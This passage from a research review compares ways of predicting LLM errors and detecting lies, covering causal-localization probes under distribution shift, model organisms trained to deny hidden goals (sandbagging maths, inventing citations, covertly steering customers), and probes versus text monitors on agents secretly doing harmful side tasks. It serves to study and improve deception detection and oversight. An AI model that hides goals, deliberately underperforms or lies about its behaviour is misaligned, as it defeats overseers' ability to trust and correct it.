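where *P*(*y*\* | *h*′) is the probability the model gives to that answer when it continues from *h*′. A swap that gives the intended answer a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one that gives it 0.1 adds about 2.30. The share of swaps on new pairs that produce the intended answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Huang and colleagues use the resulting directions, or subspace, to predict whether the model's answer to a new input is correct. Their first method, counterfactual simulation, copies the new input's values in the subspace into old inputs that the model answered correctly. Suppose the model refuses a new request in an unfamiliar format. If the copied values make the model refuse most of the old requests too, it has represented the missing signature in its usual way, and the method gives the refusal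 a high score for correctness. If few of the old answers change, the refusal probably had another cause, and the score is low.

Value probing, the second method, needs no swaps once DAS has found the subspace. It fits a classifier that predicts the variable's value, "signed" or "unsigned", from the subspace. The score is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely value, and a low score predicts a mistake. A new request may score low if it falls near the boundary between the two values or far from both. Neither method needs examples of the model's mistakes, which helps when mistakes are rare.

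### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues mainly tested Llama 3 8B on five tasks with two shifts each. The table gives the model's accuracy before and after each shift.

| Task | What the model has to do | First shift | Second shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Decide whether a price lies between two bounds | Different currency symbol (96% to 91%) | Typing errors (96% to 80%) |
| IOI | Give the name that appears only once | Chinese names (98% to 83%) | Reworded prompt (98% to 71%) |
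| RAVEL | Name the country of a city | Different language (90% to 86%) | Different worked examples (90% to 78%) |
| MMLU | Choose the right option | Different option labels (65% to 60%) | An extra option claiming that A is correct (65% to 55%) |
| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passage (97% to 96%) | Reworded prompt (97% to 92%) |

The baselines were several measures of the model's confidence, and probes fitted to activations chosen without regard to their causal role. Counterfactual simulation was best on 8 of the 10 shifts, and the paper reports that it improved AUROC by an average of 13.84% over earlier baselines.

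A test without a shift would have ranked the methods differently. On PriceTag, a probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.955 in distribution, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. With Chinese names in the IOI task, counterfactual simulation reached 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best confidence score and 0.607 for the last-token probe.

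Part of counterfactual simulation's lead over the confidence scores depended on using rules written for the task to extract the answer from the output. After the change of currency, the version with these rules scored 0.856, while a version that uses only the first tokens of the output scored 0.624, slightly below the best confidence score at 0.631. On the reworded Harry Potter prompts, the version with rules scored 0.772, the best confidence score 0.739, and the first-token version 0.655.

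### The choice of shifts and baselines

Huang and colleagues changed only details that should not affect the answer, such as a currency symbol. This is a reasonable way to test their hypothesis, because a model with a systematic method should apply it whatever the currency. But this kind of shift also suits causal localization best, because it alters the background, and the subspace is meant to contain the relevant variable and leave the background out.

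If a shift made the model use a different but equally good method, counterfactual simulation could score correct answers as mistakes, because the values in the old subspace would no longer determine the answer.

The researchers also deliberately chose shifts that notably lowered the model's accuracy. A detailed experiment on RAVEL suggests that this choice favours their method over confidence. The prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city elsewhere. The table shows the best version of each predictor for each example country.

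| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| China | 88% | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.941 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

The two predictors did equally well with examples from Vietnam, but counterfactual simulation led by 0.192 with examples from Suriname. The AUROCs in the paper's main results match those for Suriname, although the 78% accuracy given there is Panama's. So the "different worked examples" shift, one of the ten in the average, uses the country most favourable to counterfactual simulation out of seven. Confidence had its highest score across the ten shifts, 0.931, on the longer Harry Potter passages, which lowered accuracy by only one point.

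Selecting damaging shifts makes sense because users most need a warning when a model starts making more mistakes. The causal method's performance in the country results also hardly changed as the model's accuracy fell, which is a real strength. But the average gain depends on the mix of mild and severe shifts, so a user who expects mostly mild ones would gain much less.

The missing baselines matter more. The study has no LLM judge, doesn't compare repeated answers, and doesn't ask the model whether its answer is right. In the PriceTag task, a few lines of code can check the answer, and a capable judge could check it from the prompt and the reply. For UnlearnHP, the study labelled each reply by searching it for the names of the books and their author, so a judge that did the same search would score almost perfectly.

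Easy-to-check tasks are useful for finding out which internal features are robust, but they are a poor test of whether anyone needs internal features, because the black-box alternative is so easy. Methods that use internal features could be more valuable on questions that no available judge can answer, but the study does not test them on such questions.

### The same methods on code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, November 2026) tested both causal methods on code. Two language models wrote programs and then judged each one with a single "yes" or "no". The main target was whether this verdict was right, as determined by running the programs' tests.

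They used two kinds of shift. For the language shift, they fitted the predictors to solutions in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on one of the other two languages. The problems came from the same collection, but no problem appeared in both training and testing. For the benchmark shift, they moved between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. The AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder were:

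| Predictor | Familiar language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |

Under the language shift, the causal methods lost much less performance than the ordinary probe, which supports Huang and colleagues. The value probe's lead over the best non-causal method for each pair of languages averaged 0.042, with a 95% interval of ±0.021, mostly because it detected problems on which the model's verdicts are unreliable. More tuning doesn't explain this lead, because the ordinary probe could use any of 25 to 49 layers, while the causal methods could use any of only four to seven.

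The shift from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench gave the opposite result. All three trained methods scored below 0.5, slightly worse than chance, and confidence scored higher than all of them. In the shift from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, the causal methods scored slightly higher than confidence, and the ordinary probe was close to chance. Someone who tested only one of these three shifts could conclude that causal localization is clearly better than confidence, slightly better, or worse, depending on the shift.

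The advantage also depended on the model and the target. On gpt-oss, the other model, counterfactual simulation scored 0.691 under language shift, the ordinary probe 0.668 and the value probe 0.646, and neither causal method significantly beat the best non-causal one. When the target was whether the program was correct, causal localization gave no advantage on either model, and on gpt-oss the value probe was significantly worse than the best non-causal method, by 0.068. This is not very surprising, since DAS was used to find the activations that control the model's verdict, which is often wrong.

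The value probe's success on Qwen3-Coder depends on which directions it uses, not just on how few there are. Using six numbers instead of thousands leaves less room for accidental correlations, so Campos and colleagues checked whether the small size alone could explain the success by fitting value probes to three random subspaces of the same size. At the layer they had selected in distribution, the random subspaces scored between 0.48 and 0.61 on new languages, while the learned one scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

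Even so, directions that control the answer may not help to predict whether it is right. At some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but the value probe's AUROC on new languages was only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random directions. At two earlier layers, the swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, but the probe's AUROC was higher, at 0.56 to 0.68. A subspace can contain the "yes" or "no" that determines the model's output without containing information about whether that answer is correct.

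This study has no external judge either, but it includes one stronger form of elicitation. Campos and colleagues let gpt-oss reason before judging 498 programs, and the AUROC of its confidence for program correctness rose from 0.68 to 0.73. The trained methods did better than this on familiar languages, with 0.76 to 0.86, but slightly worse on new ones, where they averaged 0.67 to 0.71. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, and the reasoning took about 1,100 tokens per program. Still, it suggests that the result under language shift could change if the black-box baseline were allowed to reason before answering.

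### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Li and colleagues looked at a different problem: whether their small bracket-classifying models would follow the counting rule or the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. A revised version of the paper compares the forecast from attention patterns with one that needs no internal access at all. The baseline uses only the settings with which the researchers had trained each model: its number of layers, its width and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They tested the predictors on randomly chosen models, and then on models whose combination of depth and weight decay was absent from the data used for fitting. The AUROCs for predicting the nesting rule were:

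| Predictor | Random new models | Models with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A component that tracks nesting violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention patterns | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The first test favours the settings, and the second favours the attention patterns. Both are fair, but they suit different situations. A developer who trains another model with known settings could rely on those settings, while one who tries new settings would do better to examine the model's attention patterns. The second result is less certain because only six combinations of settings produced models of both kinds.

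Disabling the attention patterns strengthened the nesting rule in models with the most common type of violation-tracking component, but weakened it in models with a rarer type. The rarer type always attended more to brackets that violated the rule, so a simple causal account would predict the weakening. Neither result was easy to predict from familiar strings, where accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average and the effects were only weakly correlated (0.24) with those on unfamiliar strings.

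A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model can move the first auxiliary verb to the front, which is wrong, or the main one, which is right. Attention to the main verb on familiar sentences predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of 0.76. Disabling that attention had almost no effect on which rule the models followed.

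So a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. The reverse happened in gpt-oss, where the subspaces controlled the verdict but didn't predict whether it was right. Ying and colleagues found that their most general truth direction separated true from false statements in many areas, but pushing the activations along it made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers. A successful intervention is evidence about how a model works on the inputs in the experiment. To learn whether it helps with forecasts on other inputs, a researcher has to test those forecasts.

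Some behaviour may not show up on familiar inputs. Eighteen of the one-layer bracket models classified unfamiliar strings by looking at the first bracket. They could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong and the models were at least 99% accurate on those strings. Someone who had correctly identified how the models classified familiar strings would still have wrongly predicted how they would classify unfamiliar ones.

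### Rules for choosing the shift

Researchers should name the real-world change that a shift represents before they run any predictor. If a company plans to open an office in Spain, the test should use requests in Spanish. If the company replaces its model every few months, researchers should fit the predictors to one version and test them on the next. They should also state how large they expect the change to be, since results in RAVEL ranged from a tie to a lead of 0.192 depending on the example countries. If nobody can think of a situation that a shift represents, the result may still be scientifically interesting, but users can't choose a method based on it.

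A test also needs several kinds of shift. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work on probes that predict the reliability of answers and found that 54% of the papers tested only one kind. No two papers used the same combination of test datasets, and 46% left out strong baselines that need no training. Where possible, a test should change one thing at a time and then combine the changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) did this with a probe for errors in which a model mixes up facts about different people or things in a text. The probe was fitted once and beat confidence on all six models with new vocabulary, new distracting text and more interfering material. Its average lead was 0.100. It remained ahead on five of the six models when two changes were combined.

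It is hard to change only one thing at a time. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that a new task usually also changes the subject, the difficulty and the length of the answers. If performance then drops, we can't tell which of these changes the predictor failed to handle.

The test should report a separate result for each distribution shift. On Qwen3-Coder, the value probe beat confidence by 0.085 when the programming language changed, but lost by 0.067 when the shift was from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. Averaging the two gives the probe a lead of 0.009, which looks like a tie and hides both differences. A company adding a programming language should use the probe, while one moving from puzzles to practical software should use confidence.

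Finally, the test should include shifts that are likely to hurt the method its designers prefer. A probe that reads one token could be tested with a typing error at that token, and causal localization with a change that makes the model reach correct answers in a new way. Confidence could be tested on questions that the model answers confidently but incorrectly, and a judge on very long documents or false but plausible reasoning. Researchers who know a method well can usually guess what would break it, but they have little reason to test that guess on their own method. The simplest solution is to let the supporters of each method choose one of the shifts used to test the other method.

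## Can the test include facts that no transcript reveals?

Supporters of internal access would probably choose a test in which the transcripts don't reveal the answer. Suppose someone has trained copy A of the access model to secretly favour contractors, while copy B has no such goal. The company asks each copy whether it favours contractors, and both reply "No". The transcripts are identical, but only copy A is lying.

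*Telling FIBS* calls copy A's reply an introspective falsehood, because labeling it requires knowing something about the model. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation, such as the result of a database search, so the transcript is enough to label it. If activations can reveal something that text can't, tests on introspective falsehoods are the most likely to show it.

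### Identical transcripts

An LLM judge has to give identical transcripts the same score. Every comparison between a lie from copy A and an honest denial from copy B is then a tie, so even a very capable judge has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.6 would beat it, but only because the transcripts contain no information that separates the lies from the honest denials. The judge is still useful as a control, because an AUROC well above 0.5 would show that the transcripts differ in some revealing way, and the probe may rely on the same difference.

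Besides reading one denial, a black-box auditor could ask follow-up questions, prefill a confession, compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", or submit matching requests from contractors and employees and compare the decisions. Any of these methods might distinguish the copies, so a probe should have to beat these baselines.

The probe needs a control too. Two separately trained copies differ in more than their goals, so a probe could separate their denials without detecting a lie. Comparing two answers from the same copy avoids this, but then the questions differ. Crossing the two comparisons solves both problems. Suppose copy B secretly favours the sales team, and both copies answer "No" to both questions:

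| Question | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Do you favour contractors? | Lie | Honest |
| Do you favour the sales team? | Honest | Lie |

If *s* is the probe's score for lying, the effect of lying is

effect = ½ [ *s*(A, contractors) − *s*(B, contractors) + *s*(B, sales) − *s*(A, sales) ]

If the probe scores everything from copy A 0.2 higher, the first difference is 0.2, the second is −0.2, and the effect is zero. The effect is also zero if the probe gives a higher score to every answer about contractors.

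### When is a denial a lie?

The labels in the table assume that each copy believes it has its goal. Training a model to favour contractors and to deny doing so does not guarantee that belief, because the model might have learned the denial as a fixed response without having any belief about its goal.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare deception in AI models with deception in animals and people. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. Safety researchers mainly want to detect deception like the poker player's, but a trained denial may be more like the opossum's. To tell the two kinds apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about its listener and see whether its behaviour changes.

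Including facts that no transcript reveals is hard, because a prompt meant to make a model lie can have other effects. One prompt in the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also narrated its own posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing fiction. In another experiment, researchers used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

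Goyal and colleagues found that lie-detection probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. In one of these, a model claims the opposite of its established description of itself. If the prompt changed what the model believed, some of the probes' apparent errors may have been labeling errors.

The deeper problem is that labelling lies is circular. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that showing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore include only lies that some method has already detected, which may leave out the ones that are hardest to detect. The labels also favour any competitor that resembles the labelling method. For example, if researchers establish beliefs by questioning the model, a baseline that also questions the model starts with an advantage.

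One practical solution is to define a lie without settling what the model believes when it speaks. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers to each question from a model in its usual role as a helpful assistant and discards questions the model gets wrong. If the model then contradicts its usual answer while playing a character, the paper counts this as a lie. Other researchers can reproduce these labels, but a probe that does well on them has detected a departure from the usual answer, which may not involve an intention to deceive.

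Researchers also have to check that a model told to lie actually did. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), models failed to lie in 29% to 41% of the examples, depending on model size. For instance, a model told to deceive still answered "beaver" when asked which mammal builds a lodge. Labeling the examples by their instructions would count these honest answers as lies and reward a probe for detecting the instruction.

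Even correct labels for lying may not match what a user wants to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behave with equal hostility, one that conceals its hostility and one that appears to believe its own justification. On one test, a probe flagged the deceptive model every time and the believer never. The probe therefore detected lying without error but missed one of the two models that behaved harmfully.

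### Earlier model organisms

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests detectors on both prompted and trained lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, balanced accuracy was near chance in many settings, both for probes like the one Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built and for a classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions. Those results could mean that the detectors failed, or that some of the models weren't lying.

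Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. *AuditBench*, for example, verified only that its models showed the hidden behaviours strongly enough. The best evidence came from models trained to believe that the user is a man or a woman and to deny knowing, but one model trained to believe that the user is female still assumed a man in 23% of new situations.

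Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable at describing itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the original model about four of *AuditBench*'s hidden behaviours, none of which it had. It falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each behaviour, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Llama's confessions and denials are therefore both weak evidence about what it believes.

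Some labels in Liars' Bench also depend on a faulty answer key. In one setting, models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. If a model answers correctly when the question looks harmless but incorrectly when the user states a harmful purpose, the benchmark labels the incorrect answer a lie. A language model that Cooney and colleagues used to check the key disagreed with it on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. They don't know how much this affected the benchmark's results.

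Smith and colleagues found a different problem with an earlier version of this setting, in which the model had to give a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan, so it probably did not intend to deceive the user.

### Thirteen models that state their secret

Cooney and colleagues built 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning. The organisms have seven kinds of hidden behaviour, such as assuming that the user is a woman, inventing citations about AI safety, or deliberately getting maths questions wrong in English but not in other languages. The researchers described each behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses and had another model edit them for consistency. They then fine-tuned the original model on the edited responses without the system prompt.

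The finished models state the secret in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. To check that the models believed the secret they denied, the researchers discarded any response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of it. But they had trained the reasoning too, so it could be a learned habit. They therefore tested some of the models on tasks that depend on the belief without asking about it. In one task, the user asks for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models used the trained gender in 60% of such cases and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

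The study compares four detectors:

- The chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer but not its system prompt.
- The Apollo probe is the 2025 deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with a corrected threshold.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and looks for a pattern in the output probabilities, so it needs no activations.

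Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors by prompting 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They used only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The next table shows how much worse they did on the trained organisms. The figures are median balanced accuracies, except that the judge's figures for prompted lies are its scores on the two Qwen models from which the researchers built the organisms.

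| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's lead on the trained organisms comes partly from how they verified the labels. They kept only responses that reveal the secret in the chain of thought, which the judge reads. The ranking reversed on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning. There, the judge scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe 0.84.

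The probes' scores also understate how well they ranked answers. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still usually ranked a lie above an honest answer, but its threshold no longer separated the two.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, the researchers gave the system prompts about the user's gender to an ordinary Qwen 3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did little better than chance, so they don't work well on this kind of secret. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning lowered its score on the trained versions.

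### A stronger probe on the same models

These results are limited evidence that internal access reveals little about a trained secret, because both probes were simple classifiers that read one layer, and the Did-You-Lie probe was trained on lies about which country a famous city is in.

*Telling FIBS* trains probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Nearly all of the falsehoods are contextual or contradict well-known facts, so the researchers could use the same labels for every model and didn't need to verify secret beliefs. Their largest probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last question and answer. For the Qwen 3.6 organisms, it has about 7.6 million parameters, versus about 5,000 for a linear probe on one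 layer.

The researchers tested it on the Qwen 3.6 versions of the seven behaviours and compared the AUROCs with those of the Did-You-Lie probe:

| Probe | *AuditBench* behaviours | User's gender | Maths | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| One-layer linear probe trained on FIBS, weakest of four layers | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| The same, best of four layers | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
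| Largest FIBS probe | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The median rose from 0.75 to 0.94 because the probe improved, not because the secrets became easier to find. A weak internal-access method therefore makes a comparison as unfair as a weak baseline does. If an excellent judge beats a one-layer probe, we learn little about how well the best internal-access method would do. The exact gain is uncertain because the two studies used different questions and the Did-You-Lie results also include the Qwen 3.5 organisms. *Telling FIBS* attributes about half of the gain to the larger probe when the comparison uses the best single layer, and all of it when the comparison uses the worst.

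However, this comparison doesn't show that the probe found something missing from the text. The activations came from conversations that still included the chain of thought, and the researchers had kept only lies whose chain of thought a monitor had flagged. A judge that could also read the chain of thought would be the right baseline, but it would look almost perfect because of how the researchers had selected the lies.

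### The same denial without the reasoning

The main hidden-goal test in *Telling FIBS* removes the chain of thought and adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" before reading the activations. It compares each organism's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it doesn't have. The largest probe had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the maths organism.

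The researchers built the eighth organism for this study. It steers customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. It has no such goal with free customers, so its denial of the goal is false only with enterprise customers. In the comparison closest to the example of copies A and B, the probe distinguished this organism's false denials from another organism's true denials of the same goal with an AUROC of 0.995.

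A comparison within the Bird Labs model suggests that something other than lying also affects the score. With an enterprise customer, the AUROC for denials of the Bird Labs goal against denials of other goals was 0.997. With a free customer, both kinds of denial were true, so a perfect lie detector could not have told them apart, but the AUROC was still 0.745. Questions about Bird Labs may raise the score even when there is nothing to hide, or the model may keep some trace of its goal. The practical effect was small. At a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the denials with an enterprise customer and 2% of those with a free customer.

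Explaining a detector's failure can become circular, as the maths organism shows. The researchers argue that the organism may not believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it. As evidence, they report that an activation oracle also performed worst on this organism, and that the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the model answering a maths question wrongly. They may be right, but if a failed detection counts as evidence that there was no lie, no result can count against the detector. The added example also puts a wrong answer in the transcript, which a judge able to check the maths could notice.

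### Did the monitors get a fair chance?

*Telling FIBS* also compares probes with text monitors, which are LLM judges that score an agent's actions as it works. In SHADE-Arena, an agent uses software tools to complete a task, and in half of the runs it also has instructions to secretly carry out a harmful side task. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitor had 0.977. Several design choices affect how much this lead means.

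The researchers withheld the agent's chain of thought from the monitors because they expect the reasoning of future models to become less informative. That forecast is sensible to test, but a company that can read the reasoning today would want to know how a monitor performs with it. For Qwen, the probes read a version of the conversation without the earlier reasoning, so the two sides were equal in this respect. For another agent, Kimi K3, the reasoning stayed in, so the activations could reflect text that the monitor never received. This probably made little difference, because keeping the reasoning didn't noticeably help the probes on three Nemotron models.

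The monitors also did not see the system prompt, which described the side task. The agent had processed that prompt, so its activations could reflect it. The probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the instruction, because the agent's steps before it began the side task followed the same prompt and counted as harmless. Still, information about the side task in the activations should make the task easier to recognize. One defence of this comparison is that an agent with a harmful goal of its own would also have information about that goal, and the system prompt stands in for it.

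Some commercial monitors refused to score certain steps. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of the steps that counted as part of the side task and about 5% of the harmless ones, mostly because of its provider's cybersecurity policy. The researchers treated a refusal as the highest possible suspicion. They explain that counting refusals as unsuspicious would have put the monitor's AUROC at or below chance, and that dropping them would have removed more than half of the harmful steps. But because Opus refused about 5% of harmless steps, no threshold could keep false alarms to 1%, so its recorded detection rate at that level was zero. The main comparison therefore uses open-weight monitors, and it doesn't show how well Opus would have done if it had answered.

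The researchers set each detector's threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself, limiting false alarms to 1%. Doing this for both probes and monitors keeps the comparison even, but a company would have to choose a threshold in advance. When the agent was Qwen, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the Kimi K3 monitor on SHADE-Arena and a similar benchmark. When the agent was Kimi K3, the GPT-6.1 Sol monitor beat the best probe on SHADE-Arena by 65.1% to 64.5%, although the researchers ran that monitor with low reasoning effort.

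In the hidden-goal test, the strongest black-box baseline was to ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and take the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes". This self-report score had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, against 0.908 for the largest probe. Self-report led by 0.16 and 0.13 on the organisms with a belief about the user's gender, while the probe led by about 0.05 on the organisms that invent citations or give some users overly positive feedback.

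The activation oracle did slightly better than both, with a median AUROC of 0.94. On every organism it matched self-report or beat it by up to 0.08, so the activations may contain slightly more information than the model's own answer. The oracle also read all 64 layers at every token and takes far more compute to run than a probe.

Internal access had a clearer advantage over self-report on politically sensitive questions, where models developed in China sometimes give false answers. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, every probe scored at least 0.98 with the follow-up question, while self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the Qwen models. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by reading them and judging whether they were false, so a company that can use Haiku already has a black-box method for finding these falsehoods. The probe's advantage depends on the researchers'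 assumption that the company has access only to models with the same censorship.

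## Which scores, thresholds and error bars make a difference credible?

Even with reliable labels, which predictor wins can depend on the metric. On Cooney and colleagues' trained organisms, the Did-You-Lie probe beat the Apollo probe 0.65 to 0.52 on median balanced accuracy, but the two tied on AUROC at 0.75. AUROC depends only on how a predictor ranks the cases, while balanced accuracy also depends on its threshold, the score above which it classifies a reply as a lie.

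### Ranking problems or ranking attempts

AUROC can itself be misleading when a test includes several attempts at each problem. Suppose a model tries two problems ten times each. It solves problem A nine times and problem B once. A predictor ignores the attempts and gives 0.9 to everything from A and 0.1 to everything from B. These are the success rates of a coding agent on two real programming tasks that Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, use as an example. There are ten correct attempts and ten wrong ones, which make 100 pairs:

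| Correct attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 81 | 81 |
| From A | From A | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| From B | From B | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| From B | From A | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC, which uses all the pairs, is 0.90. The within-problem AUROC uses only the 18 pairs from the same problem and is 0.5, so the predictor can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. In general,

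pooled = *w* × within + (1 − *w*) × between

where *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. It is 0.18 here but shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. In one of the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, *w* was about 0.0007. Even a perfect ability to separate good and bad attempts at the same task would have raised the pooled AUROC there by less than 0.001.

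*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) used this distinction to examine a published claim that activations within the first four tokens of a model's reasoning reveal whether its answer will be right. A rebuilt version of the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on maths problems, but a within-problem AUROC of 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare. A predictor that used only the success rate of the other attempts at each problem had a pooled AUROC of 0.981. Later checks found some information about individual attempts, but it was concentrated in three problems that the model rarely got wrong.

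Pooling answers across questions also raises the AUROC of black-box predictors. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a confidence measure based on the model's output scores had an AUROC of 0.799 with pooling, but only 0.583 when comparing answers to the same question.

The main result of *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* is that the causal methods beat the ordinary probe in pooled AUROC on Qwen3-Coder when the programming language changed. Within problems, however, all the trained methods scored between 0.616 and 0.618, so the causal methods were no better at finding the wrong verdicts on a given problem. On gpt-oss, the ordinary probe had the highest within-problem score of the three, at 0.652, compared with 0.635 for counterfactual simulation and 0.576 for the value probe.

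The pooled lead is still useful to someone deciding which problems need proper testing. But a predictor may identify difficult problems from their text alone, and the study has no classifier trained on that text. When the target was whether the program was correct, a probe on Qwen3-Coder's activations from before it had written any code reached 0.891 on familiar languages. A probe on activations from after the model had processed the finished program reached slightly less, 0.886. The pre-code probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.514.

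If a test has only one attempt per problem, *w* is zero and the within-problem score is undefined. In that case, Bulut recommends comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the question.

### Setting the threshold

A company that acts on a predictor's scores has to choose a threshold. It can do this by fixing the false-positive rate, the share of honest replies that the predictor flags as lies. At 100,000 honest replies a day, even a 1% rate produces 1,000 false alarms. The relevant score is then the share of lies that the predictor catches at that threshold, which can rank predictors differently than AUROC does.

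Suppose a probe scores 80% of lies above every honest reply and spreads the other 20% evenly among the honest replies. A judge scores every lie above 85% of the honest replies, but spreads the lies evenly among the remaining 15%.

| Predictor | AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.900 | 80.2% |
| Judge | 0.925 | 6.7% |

The judge has the better AUROC, but the company should use the probe.

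Researchers set the threshold by scoring control replies known to be honest and finding the score that only 1% of them exceed. With 100 control replies, a single unusual reply can determine the result. With 1,000, the false-positive rate on further replies of the same kind still has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

The score calculation can also go wrong. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the method described in the original paper and the released code.

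The probe scores each token, and a response's score is the average over its tokens. The threshold should therefore have been the average score that 1% of control responses exceed, but the released code used the score that 1% of individual tokens across all control responses exceed. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the detection rate on a dataset of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%.

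The direction of the change is surprising. Single tokens usually vary more than averages, so a threshold based on tokens should normally be too strict and catch fewer lies. Here it must have been too lenient, because the correct threshold caught fewer lies than the token-based one. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why, but differences in response length could. Suppose 97 control responses have 200 tokens each, with token scores up to 0.4 and averages near 0.2, and three short ones have ten tokens each and averages around 0.7. The short responses contribute only 0.15% of the tokens, so the token-based threshold is just below 0.4. All three short responses exceed it, and the false-positive rate is 3% instead of 1%. The correct threshold would be near 0.7, and the probe would miss any lie with an average between the two thresholds.

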